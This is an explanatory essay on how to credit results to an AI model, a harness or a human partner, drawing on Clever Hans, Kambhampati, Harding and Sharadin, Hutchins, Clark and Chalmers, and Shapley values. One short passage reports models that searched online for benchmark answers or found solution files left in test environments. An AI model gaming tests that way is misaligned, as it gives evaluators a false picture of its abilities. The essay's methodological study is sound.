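# Crediting the model or the interaction: how capability is attributed in human-AI systems

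## What a capability claim is about: the model, the tool or the person using it

A capability claim is a statement about what something can do, such as pass a bar examination or write a phishing email. In artificial intelligence, the claim is usually about a model, the trained network at the core of a product such as a chatbot. People infer these claims from results, but a result often has more than one source. A person may have framed the problem, a program may have kept track of the earlier steps, and a calculator may have done the sums. Attribution means deciding whether a result supports a claim about the model alone or only about the model together with the person and tools involved.

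Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot for a patient's dose of a drug. The model picks the right formula and passes the numbers to a calculator program. The pharmacist sees that the result is about twice what it should be, realises that the model entered the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, and asks again, this time getting the correct dose. If this is reported as "the model can calculate drug doses", a hospital might let the software set doses without supervision, whereas "a pharmacist can calculate drug doses with the model" gives it no reason to remove the pharmacist.

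The report that credits the model alone makes a *component-level claim* that one part can do something. The report that mentions the pharmacist makes an *interaction-level claim* that the model can do something together with a named kind of person, tool or software.

### Clever Hans

An early, well-documented case of a wrong component-level claim is that of Hans, a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin. In 1900 von Osten began teaching Hans as a school would teach a child, with a blackboard and spoken explanations. Vezzani (2013) recounts in *The Elberfeld Horses* that by 1904 he was exhibiting Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic and understand German. If someone asked what three times four was, Hans tapped the ground twelve times. A scientific commission assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to find out how Hans did it.

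The main experiments, which Pfungst describes in *Clever Hans*, varied only whether the questioner knew the answer. In the addition tests, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man heard the other's number, so only Hans could have known the total. They then repeated each sum, this time knowing the answer.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
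|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a written word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst put the few successes in the right-hand column down to chance. He then looked for how Hans was getting the answers. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort from them could not explain the failures.

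The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the person bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the person's head jerked upward, so slightly that onlookers did not notice, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He then asked for the sum of 3 and 4, stayed bent until 14, and got 14.

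Hans could not read, count or add, but he could notice movements too small for most people to see, and link them to a few movements of his hoof. The questioner did the arithmetic. Observers had witnessed a joint skill, and an accurate claim about it has to state its conditions: Hans could tap out a sum if a person who knew the answer stood in view and close by. That claim also predicts his failures. In Pfungst's distance tests, his responses were accurate up to three and a half metres, and none was correct beyond four and a half. Whether the claim holds also depends on the person, because Hans did much worse for several men whose head movements came too early or too late.

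Von Osten was probably not cheating. Pfungst thought it highly improbable that he had trained the horse to respond to signals or knew he was giving any. People's sincerity is therefore poor evidence of who or what has a skill.

Taking away one helper may also leave another in place. Karl Krall, a jeweller who inherited Hans, taught new horses at Elberfeld, and visitors reported correct answers even when the questioner did not know them. Vezzani reports that Faustinus Edelberg, a professional conjurer, studied the horses in 1913 and found that one horse, Muhamed, performed only when he could perceive the groom, who shook his head slightly to stop the tapping. Krall ended the inquiry before Edelberg could work out how the groom might have controlled the other horses, so cueing by the groom is only a likely explanation for them, though a firm one for Muhamed.

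Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, saw the same pattern in a common way of using language models, in which a person reads each answer and keeps asking for new attempts until one is right. If the person already knows which answers are right, the model may be guessing while the person steers it, perhaps unintentionally. Kambhampati would ask three questions about any such result: whether a person or a program does the re-prompting, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only tell the model to try again.

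Kambhampati places the credit and blame for the final accuracy squarely on the person, which is more than the set-up can establish. Pfungst gave the horse Clever Hans the same tasks with a questioner who did not know the answer, and the score collapsed. Repeated prompting without that comparison does not show how much help the model needed. A model that produces a sound plan at the third attempt has also contributed something, whereas Hans had no part in arriving at the number. Kambhampati's experiments ran from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which are now old systems, but his three questions apply to any model.

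### Performance, capability and the parts of an AI system

*Performance* is what someone observed under given conditions, and *capability* is the ability they infer from it. The 98% on the number cards was an accurate record of the horse's performance, but it was wrong to infer that the horse could read numbers. Inferring an AI system's capability well requires knowing the conditions, and therefore what the system consisted of.

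The *model* is a smaller part of the system than most users suppose. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into tokens, and an inference procedure turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token from them. Companies also add hidden instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and calls to search systems that the chat window may not display. Harding and Sharadin treat all of this as background conditions of a test. They present this as a choice about where to draw the model's boundary, and defend it by arguing that evaluators already vary these things when they test models.

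If they are right, nobody ever observes a model entirely by itself. A model's score is its score under some set of conditions, and a claim about one component is justified to the extent that the result holds when those conditions change.

For systems that act in several steps, the largest of the conditions is the *harness*, the software that runs the model on a task. Some writers say "scaffold". Claude Code and Codex, two programs that let a model work on a computer, are examples. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness *h* as three procedures (*C*, *U*, *T*) that form a loop:

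- *C* builds the context, which is everything the model will see at this step: instructions, descriptions of tools, and whatever part of the history the harness has kept.
- The model *m* responds to that context. *U* then carries out the response in the task environment, collects what comes back and updates the record.
- *T* decides whether to stop. If it does not stop the run, the loop begins again with the updated record.

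On this definition, an agent is the pair (*m*, *h*), and Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent's score should be attributed to the pair. A *tool* is an external function the model can call through the harness, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. In the pharmacist's case, the calculator was a tool, and the harness was the software that passed numbers between the model and the calculator.

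*Elicitation* is the work testers do on prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do. It can mislead in two ways, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. If testers do too little, they miss abilities that the model does not show under default settings. Testers who do it badly can overfit, adjusting their prompts until the model does well on the same questions that produce the final score. The guide therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets: a handful for first experiments, typically 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% to be used only once, for the reported result.

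Elicitation is also human work. A high score after weeks of expert tuning is a poor guide to what an ordinary user will get on a first attempt, though it may still be a fair estimate of what the model can do when an expert uses it.

### Three claims in similar words

The pharmacist's dose could end up in a report in any of three forms.

The claim that a model can calculate doses implies that it would also succeed with another hospital's software, with a different calculator or none, and with a user who would never notice that a weight was in pounds instead of kilograms. To support the claim, someone must have changed or removed the original software, calculator and user and found that the model still succeeded.

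The claim "the model with this calculator and this record system can calculate doses" predicts success only while the software stays the same, so it does not predict what will happen after the supplier replaces the record system. The pharmacist's case does not establish this claim, because the software by itself returned a wrong dose.

The claim that a hospital pharmacist with the model can calculate doses lets us predict success for other pharmacists who have similar training and check the figure in a similar way. We can't use it to predict how a patient at home would do, because the patient may not know what a plausible dose looks like.

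Harding and Sharadin distinguish the first and last of these forms as "*M* is able to do *X*", where *M* is a model, and "*U* is able to do *X* using *M*", where *U* is a user. In their example, it may be false that a model can create malware but true that inexperienced programmers can create malware using it.

None of the three claims guarantees another. A person can supply what the model lacks, so success with a person does not show that the model would succeed alone. A person can also leave out a fact the model needs or fail to recognise a good answer, so the model's success alone does not show that people will succeed with it. Even a model that succeeds alone can fail with tools if the harness drops the part of the record that held the answer or ends the run too soon. The term "a person" is also too vague to support predictions, because experts' results with a model are weak evidence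 of how novices would do with it. Similarly, Hans's performance for von Osten was weak evidence of how he would perform for a stranger.

How well any of these claims applies to a new setting depends on how closely the test resembled that setting. Psychologists call this *ecological validity*. Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with a model that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. If users will mostly give it reviews of romantic comedies, the test should contain a large share of those. The people and software in the test should also resemble those in the new setting. A test with trained pharmacists is much closer to work in a pharmacy than to a website for patients.

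### Errors in both directions

*Overclaiming*, in attribution, means crediting the model with what a person or a tool did. Clever Hans is the classic example, and Kambhampati found similar cases in published research on planning. On his reading, several papers reported planning ability in language models when people had done the hard part, which is fitting the steps together so that they do not interfere with each other, by correcting the plan through repeated prompts.

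A model can also get help from the test environment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists cases in which models searched for a benchmark's answers online or found solution files left in the test environment. The recorded score is then an accurate measure of performance but very weak evidence that the model can solve the problems, although it does show some ability to find things.

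*Underclaiming* is the opposite mistake of blaming the model for failures caused by a poor interface, harness or user. Wang and colleagues point out that the same low score on a medical task can come from a wrong answer, no answer or work that stopped halfway. When they ran the same models under different harnesses, the harnesses usually differed more in how often they delivered an answer than in their scores on questions they had all answered. Anyone who counted each missing answer as a gap in the model's medical knowledge would have misread a good part of the results.

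Other causes are harder to see. A company that hosts a model may run a compressed or wrongly configured version of it, and the score will drop with no visible reason. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Pfungst's comparison with the blinders is a good pattern for dealing with such doubts. He showed that Hans failed with blinders on when the questioner was out of sight, and succeeded with them still on when the questioner came into view. From the second result, he could tell that the failure came from not seeing the questioner rather than from wearing blinders.

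One result can contain both errors. A harness may hide a model's weak arithmetic by supplying a calculator, and also make the model look unable to find facts in a long patient record by cutting the record short. The total score doesn't reveal either error, and because the two may partly cancel, the score can look plausible even when the credit is wrong.

### Who relies on the answer

Researchers who compare models have to hold the harness, the settings and the human help constant, or vary them in a planned way, to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models. A firm that buys a product gets a model in a particular harness and gives it to its own staff, so even a well-supported claim about the model alone is of limited use to it. The US standards institute NIST names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of AI evaluation reports in its notice for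 *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft testing method.

Regulators have begun to address this question in their rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their evaluations have external validity, meaning that test results carry over to real conditions.

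People who assess how dangerous a model is may need all three claims at once. If the model might act without supervision, they need to know what it can do with the tools within its reach. If it might help someone make a weapon, they need to know how much a person of a certain skill gains from it beyond what an internet search already provides, which evaluators call *uplift*. A model can look harmless when it works alone and still help someone with the one part of the task they couldn't do themselves.

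## Arguments for crediting a part or crediting the whole

When the pharmacist noticed that the model had entered pounds instead of kilograms, one observer might have concluded that the model can calculate doses but used the wrong unit. Another might have concluded that it can't, and that the pharmacist made up for this. They would agree on what happened but disagree about what an ability is and who has it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about both questions, first for people and more recently for language models.

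### What it means for a model to "try"

Harding and Sharadin begin with a view they think most machine-learning practitioners hold: a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and settings. They agree that success must be reliable. To show why, they imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. By luck it could produce any answer a language model produces, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. They also agree that poor conditions can hide an ability. Kevin, their imaginary vase expert, can tell Ming vases from forgeries even if he fails in a badly lit room.

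Their objection is that this view counts some coincidences as abilities. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorised these vases' labels, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition and he is sorting by condition. Language models have succeeded in both ways. One study they cite found that BERT, an early language model, relied largely on three shortcuts to judge whether one statement follows from others, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Another found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

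They therefore propose a *conditional analysis*, on which a model *M* can do *X* when, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across many questions: if aiming at *X* is the best explanation of *M*'s output, then *M* succeeds at *X*. They call the part after "if" *trying*, without claiming that a model has intentions.

They test for trying by changing the input in two ways. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. The answer should change if the person changes 23 to 24, but stay the same if the person only rewords the question as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to say 57 whatever the question fails the first check, and a model told to name a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. Each may have given the right answer, but neither was adding. A model that passes both checks but gets the sum wrong counts as trying and failing.

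An evaluator who follows this analysis asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that fail the checks. If the remaining outputs are reliably right under at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin warn against trusting the result if the model tried on only a few of the questions.

The analysis separates two effects of a prompt. Worked examples can get the model to try the intended task instead of another, while a request for step-by-step reasoning makes the model more likely to succeed when it tries. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often, so the ability remains. Evaluators who compare models should therefore give each model the prompt that suits it best, as long as the model is still trying. This rules out a prompt that contains the answer, because a model that copies an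 answer is not working it out.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their checks can't distinguish between two abilities that would always produce the same outputs. The checks also work poorly for a task such as translation, where almost any change to the input should change the output.

The analysis also has a problem when a model has had help, because it requires success under *some* background conditions and does not fully settle which aids those conditions may include. Harding and Sharadin treat the method of drawing outputs from the model as a background condition, and some methods draw many answers and keep one. If a program that keeps the best answer can be a background condition, it is hard to see why a person who does the same cannot. Requiring the model to try doesn't solve this problem, since every discarded answer may have been a real attempt.

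They do offer a partial solution, the *fixed point* perspective. If some feature of the set-up stays the same in every evaluation, evaluators may treat it as part of the model. When the software around a model becomes complex enough, evaluators may treat the combination as a new model. Under this rule, a person who helps in one test but not the next is not part of the model.

### The cockpit that remembers

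Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, observed more than 100 flights from airline cockpits. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, he argues that some abilities belong to a whole working system, and that it is a mistake to look for them inside one person.

His example is a landing in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80. As an airliner slows down, the crew must extend its slats and flaps, movable surfaces that let the wing produce enough lift at low speed. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The crew handles these speeds in three steps:

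1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot reads the weight from a display and opens a booklet at the card for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots as the minimum with slats and flaps retracted, and 128 knots as the landing speed with flaps at 40 degrees.
2. Both pilots slide small markers, called speed bugs, to the right speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. They later check them against each other's dials and the card.
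3. As the aircraft slows, the needle on the dial approaches a bug. The pilot who is flying calls out the next flap setting, and the other pilot moves the handle.

Speed bugs let pilots simply see that the needle is close to a marker, instead of having to remember each speed, read the dial and compare two numbers. Hutchins thinks it is wrong to call the bugs memory aids, as people commonly do, because they don't improve a pilot's memory. The pilots, cards and dials remember the speeds together. Someone who concluded from a hundred safe landings that pilots have an excellent memory for numbers would be crediting one part with a property of the whole.

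In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins repeats a criticism of his own field from his book *Cognition in the Wild*. He says cognitive scientists observed people working with other people and with tools, and mistook what they saw for properties of whatever is inside the person. Bazerman (1996), reviewing the book, inferred that, on this view, computer models of thought are models of the formal symbol systems that people invented, not of human thinking.

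Parts may still have abilities of their own. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) draw the boundary of a cognitive process around the elements that work together on a task, wherever those elements are, so the boundary can differ from one task to the next. Hutchins (2008) also accepts that researchers can productively study what goes on inside individuals.

The cockpit account is a simplified description based on an airline's operations manual and on observation. It includes no experiment in which pilots flew without the bugs, and Hutchins says that we cannot know how well or how long the pilots themselves remember the speeds. He shows only that the crew can land safely without relying on that memory. Similarly, when a model gets its sums right with a calculator, the result is no evidence either way about whether it could have done them without one, because the calculator made mental arithmetic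 unnecessary.

### Otto's notebook and the mathematician's pencil

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) go further in *The Extended Mind*, arguing that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason not to call this thinking, since everyone would call it thinking if it happened in the head. They say such cases demand a "spread of epistemic credit".

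Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too. They argue that Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory.

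A notebook would qualify only if it met the conditions that Otto's does. He uses it constantly, can easily get at the information and accepts what he reads without question. Each entry is also there because he once consciously accepted it. By these conditions, the pharmacist's chatbot is not part of the pharmacist's mind, because the pharmacist checks its answers before accepting them.

Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that a person's real abilities are those they can take anywhere. They reply that the relevant test is whether a resource is reliably there when the person needs it. A calculator can meet that standard, and even a brain is sometimes unavailable, for example during sleep.

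In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa answer with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Two things are coupled when they are connected and affect each other. Adams and Aizawa object that coupling an object to a thinker does not make the object part of the thinking, and that what goes on inside the object matters too. Shapiro illustrates their objection with a shovel. Someone may need a shovel to dig a hole, but their muscles do not extend into it.

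If a person performs worse when an object is taken away, that shows the person depended on the object, but it is not enough to show that the object was part of the person's mind. People dig worse without a shovel, but that doesn't make the shovel part of their minds. This is an objection to one of Clark and Chalmers's arguments for the extended mind, which is that taking away the external part lowers performance just as removing part of the brain would.

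The comparison between Otto and Inga is harder to dismiss, because it relies on the notebook doing the same job as a memory, not just on its being connected to Otto. The two sides can't settle whether the job is the same without agreeing on what makes a process mental, and they don't agree on that. Even if an argument for the extended mind is bad, that doesn't prove the mind is confined to the skull.

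Most capability claims don't depend on whether the part or the whole deserves the credit. Both sides can agree that Otto finds the museum with his notebook and probably wouldn't without it. The claim becomes misleading only when someone leaves out the notebook, and this does little harm if Otto always carries it. Leaving out a mathematician who spent an afternoon checking a model's proofs does more harm, because few of the model's other users will have her help.

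### When the test causes the failure

A student who knows the material may still fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think that researchers too often overlook this possibility with language models. They define *competence* as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under fair testing conditions. Conditions are fair when nothing outside the competence interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf call such outside influences *auxiliary factors* and describe three kinds.

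An extra demand in a test can hide a model's capability. One study tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar. The researchers could ask a model which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produced better results, which suggests that some models track grammar but have trouble answering questions about it. Unequal help can also distort a comparison. People once outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

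The second kind is a limit on computation. Making a model answer without writing out intermediate steps is loosely like making a person do a sum without pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf demonstrate this limit with an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. They had it complete a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of refinement the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". Nobody gave it a hint during the extra rounds, so the improvement must have come from the model.

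The third kind is interference inside the model. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Memorised answers were still worsening the networks' results on new problems after a general method for solving them had formed.

If Millière and Rathkopf are right, a model that succeeds only with an aid may have had the competence all along. It is hard to tell whether an aid removes an obstacle or supplies a missing part of the ability. To distinguish the two, they count a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability the test is meant to measure.

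A dispute about analogies shows how hard this rule can be to apply. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also required counting positions in the alphabet, which models could not do reliably without a tool such as a program that runs code.

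An experimenter can give the model a counting tool and see whether it then solves the puzzles. Success would show that the model with the tool can solve them, but whether the model alone can reason by analogy would still depend on whether that ability includes finding one's place in an unfamiliar alphabet. Researchers have to decide this when they define the ability, ideally before they see the results.

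### When the person knows the answer

Kambhampati warns that repeated prompting can lead to the opposite error. A person who knows the right answer and stops prompting when it appears can make a guessing model look accurate.

His view is compatible with much of what Millière and Rathkopf say, since they warn against reading too much into a model's failures, while his warning is about its successes. They also exclude lucky successes from fair testing conditions. He asks whether a prompt adds knowledge about the problem, and "think step by step" adds none. All three could therefore accept that a model has an ability even if it fails when it must answer at once, as long as it succeeds when it can work through the problem first.

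The main conflict is over whether checking a plan is part of the ability to plan. A model might write ten plans, one of which works, but be unable to tell which. Millière and Rathkopf do not discuss such a case, but their rule could be extended to treat recognising the good plan as a demand separate from planning, like answering a question about grammar. A person who pointed out the good plan would then be removing an obstacle. For Kambhampati, knowing that a plan will work is a large part of being able to plan, so the same person would be supplying the ability.

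Which view fits better depends on the claim. If a company wants software to make and carry out plans unsupervised, checking the plans is part of the software's job, and Kambhampati's view is safer. If a human planner wants ideas and will check them, it is reasonable to credit the model with producing a workable plan.

People who credit the model and people who credit the interaction would disagree about hints. If a person tells the model that step four uses a truck that has already left, the remark may clear up a confusion or supply something the model could not have worked out. An experimenter can test this by sending other copies of the model an unrelated remark of the same length. If those copies recover as often as the ones given the hint, the hint's content was not what helped.

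Pfungst's method suggests a similar test for re-prompting. The experimenter could say "try again" after right answers as well as wrong ones, so that the message no longer signals whether the answer was right. A model that can solve the problem should usually return to the right answer, while one that is guessing should often switch to a wrong one. But a model may also abandon a right answer because the user seems unhappy with it, so the results need careful interpretation.

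### Five working tests

These arguments suggest five tests for deciding how to credit a joint result. The set is a synthesis, although some tests come fairly directly from one or two authors.

*Substitution* tests whether the result holds when an evaluator keeps the model and the task the same but replaces the person with another expert, a beginner or an automatic message. It combines the removal of parts that Clark and Chalmers describe with Harding and Sharadin's way of testing an explanation by changing the circumstances. If the model succeeds with a second expert, it doesn't need the first one in particular, but it may still need an expert.

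The *information* criterion is whether the partner supplied any of the solution's content. It comes from Kambhampati's question about what the prompts add and from Harding and Sharadin's reason for excluding prompts that contain the answer. To apply it, someone reads the full transcript and marks every idea in the final answer that first appeared in the partner's messages.

*Selection* concerns whether the partner picked a success out of many attempts. It comes from Harding and Sharadin's reliability requirement and Kambhampati's question about who certifies the answer. The evaluator needs to know the number of attempts, including the discarded ones. If attempts are independent and each has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A model that is right 10% of the time therefore has about a 65% chance of producing at least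 one right answer in ten attempts. Someone who sees only the selected answers could think the model is much better than it is.

Under the *decision* test, the evaluator credits whoever made the decisive choices. This test is also a synthesis, closest to the way Hutchins follows each step through the cockpit. At each step, the evaluator asks whether a different choice would have changed the result. Several people may have made decisive choices, so the test often fails to single anyone out. For example, the flaps move at the right time only if one pilot calls for them and the other moves the handle.

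The *normal conditions* question is whether the aid is part of ordinary use. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from one that holds only in a particular setting. In their example, Kevin has memorised certain vases and works for an auctioneer who handles no others. He can detect forgeries in that job, even if he couldn't do so elsewhere. Clark and Chalmers's requirement of reliable coupling also supports looking at ordinary use. Normal conditions can differ from Millière and Rathkopf's fair conditions. Letting a model reason for a week may be a fair test of what it can do without showing how well a product that has to answer in seconds will perform.

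### One proof and nine rejected drafts

Suppose a mathematician asks a model to prove a lemma, a small result she needs for a larger proof. She has no proof of her own but can recognise a mistake. She rejects nine drafts, each time telling the model only that the proof is wrong and to try again. The tenth draft is correct.

| Test | What happened, or probably would | Where it puts the credit |
|---|---|---|
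| Substitution | Another mathematician would probably have got the proof. A student who believed the first draft would not. | The model with a competent checker |
| Information | The mathematician supplied no step of the proof. | The model |
| Selection | She picked one correct draft out of ten. | The model and the mathematician together |
| Decision | The model chose the steps. She chose the lemma and decided when to stop. | Both |
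| Normal conditions | Mathematicians normally check proofs. Many users of a homework website cannot. | Depends on where people will use the model |

The clearest disagreement is between information and selection. The information test favours the model because ten verdicts of "right" or "wrong" carry at most ten bits, enough to pick one item out of 1,024 but far too little to specify a proof. UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random, would have had practically no chance of producing a correct proof in ten drafts. With a multiple-choice question, the verdicts would contribute much more. If the person rejects three of four options, only the right one is left, and the model needs no knowledge to find it.

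The selection test gives reason for caution about the next lemma. If every draft had the same independent chance of being right, the best estimate of that chance from this one case is 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25% to 34%, so a single request for a similar proof could have anywhere from a one in four hundred to a one in three chance of producing a correct one. Even this range may be too narrow, because lemmas differ in difficulty and the later drafts may have benefited from the earlier rejections.

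Small changes to the story would shift the credit. If the mathematician had written "induction fails here, try a counting argument" after the sixth draft, and the final proof used a counting argument, she would have supplied an important part of the solution. If a proof-checking program had rejected the drafts, her checking would have been unnecessary, and the credit for the selection would go to the model and its software.

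The tests bear on different claims, so it makes no sense to count how many favour the model. The case supports the claims that the model produced a correct proof within ten drafts without being given any of its steps, and that a mathematician who could spot errors obtained a proof with its help. It does not support the claim that the model can reliably prove such lemmas by itself. Testing that would require giving it many similar lemmas and marking only the first draft of each.

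## Why a joint result cannot always be divided

The mathematician who got her proof at the tenth draft could not use the proof alone to justify saying that the model did 80% of the work, or any other share. She would also need to know what she and the model would each have achieved without the other, and even then, different ways of calculating the shares could give different answers.

### Four scores from one exam

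Suppose an examiner sets 100 questions worth one point each and records a score for every combination of a person and a model.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the person | 0 | 60 |
| With the person | 40 | 90 |

The baseline of zero matters because blind guessing on a multiple-choice exam with four options would earn about 25 points out of 100, and the examiner would have to subtract those from the other scores before crediting anyone.

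How much the model contributes depends on whether the examiner adds it before or after the person. The model raises the score from 0 to 60 when added first, but from 40 to 90, or 50 points, when added second. The person likewise contributes 40 points when added first and 30 when added second. The two larger contributions sum to 100 and the two smaller ones to 80, while the pair scored 90.

The *interaction term* measures the mismatch. It is the part of the joint result that remains after the separate effects have been added up:

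both − person alone − model alone + neither = 90 − 40 − 60 + 0 = −10

Adding the "neither" score at the end corrects for subtracting the baseline twice, once with each standalone score. If the interaction term is zero, each part contributes the same amount whether it is added first or second, so the total is easy to divide.

The interaction term can be negative even if the person and the model did not get in each other's way. Both may have been able to answer ten of the same questions, and the pair got every question that either could answer alone. They may have had no questions in common, and the pair missed ten that one of them could answer alone. Or they may have had twenty in common, so that at least one of them could answer 80, and the pair got those and ten more that neither could answer alone. The term is −10 in all three cases, and only the results for individual questions would tell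 them apart. The pair also beat the better standalone score by 30 points, so a partnership can be very useful even when the interaction term is negative.

A simpler idea is to divide the model's standalone score by the joint score. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, call this the dependency ratio. Here it is 60/90, or 67%. The same calculation for the person gives 44%, and the two add up to 111%. Di Santi and Florida warn against treating the ratio as a strict share, and note that it rises above 1 whenever the pair scores lower than the model alone.

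### The Shapley value

Game theorists have a standard way to divide a joint result into shares that add up to the total. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines players joining a group one at a time in a random order. A player's value is the average amount that player adds on joining, across all possible orders.

A person and a model can arrive in only two orders. The model adds 60 or 50, depending on the order, so its Shapley value is the average, 55. The person adds 40 or 30, so the person's value is 35. The two values sum to 90, as they should. With only two parts, each value can be computed more directly as what the part adds to the baseline on its own plus half the interaction term.

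In *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the conditions that lead to a split of half each. The shares must add up to the whole result. Two players who always add the same amount must get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything must get nothing. If a game consists of two separate games added together, each player's share must be the sum of their shares in the two. Only the Shapley value meets all of these conditions. Jackson and colleagues point out that other conditions lead to other allocations, so someone who rejects one of these can defend a different split.

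When neither part can do anything alone, the credit each receives depends heavily on the conditions compared. Suppose a model can write the control program for a laboratory instrument but cannot load the samples, while a technician can load the samples but cannot write the program. Out of 100 tests, they complete 80 together, and none are completed when either or both are absent. Adding either one to the other raises the total from 0 to 80, so their marginal contributions (what each adds to the other) sum to 160, twice what the pair achieved. The interaction term is also 80, so it accounts for the entire result.

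The Shapley split assigns 40 tests each to the model and the technician, because their scores are the same and the condition of equal treatment requires equal shares. This is a convention. The experiment showed that the work needs both of them, not that the technician was responsible for 40 tests. The dependency ratio does worse here. It is 0 for the model, and Di Santi and Florida use the remainder as an indicator of the human contribution, so the technician would appear to have done everything, despite also scoring 0 alone.

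The split also depends on how many parts someone divides the system into. If the laboratory lists the harness as a third necessary part, each part gets about 27 tests, and the model's share falls from 40 even though nothing in the laboratory has changed.

Adding a spare person also changes the shares. In an example from Shapley, one trader owns a right glove and another a left glove. A pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless, so each trader's value is 50 cents. If a second trader joins with a right glove, the value of the left glove's owner rises to about 67 cents, and each of the others gets about 17. If a laboratory had two technicians, either of whom could load the samples, the same calculation would give the model credit for about 53 tests and each technician credit for about 13, even though the laboratory could run just as many tests with only one of them. Shapley contrasts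 his "fair division" with a competitive market, in which the price of the glove in oversupply would fall to zero.

### Lewontin's bricklayers

Biologists faced the same problem when they tried to divide credit between genes and environment. Lewontin (1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that when causes interact, nobody can say how much of a single result each one produced. In his example, if two men lay bricks, their work can be fairly compared by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

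Researchers therefore often ask how much of the variation in height among many plants is associated with genetic differences, rather than how much of one plant's height came from its genes. Analysis of variance answers this by dividing the variance, which is the average squared distance of the heights from their mean, into shares. An evaluator can likewise report what share of the variance in AI scores is associated with the model and what share with the harness.

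Lewontin objected that these shares describe only the population that someone happened to sample. Two invented models in two invented harnesses show why:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 |
| Model B | 40 | 80 |

If the evaluator uses the two harnesses equally often, both models average 60, so the model accounts for none of the variance and the interaction for all of it. Now suppose that the models and the two types of harness stay the same, but nine out of every ten harnesses in the sample behave like harness 1. Model A then averages 76 and model B averages 44, so the model accounts for 64% of the variance and the interaction for 36%.

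In Lewontin's own example, one genotype performs better in the cold and the other in the heat. A population living mostly in the cold would show a strong effect of genotype, even if the two genotypes performed equally well on average over the whole range of temperatures.

A small share is also ambiguous. The harness might account for little of the variance because these models work well in any harness, or because the evaluator chose five harnesses that were nearly alike.

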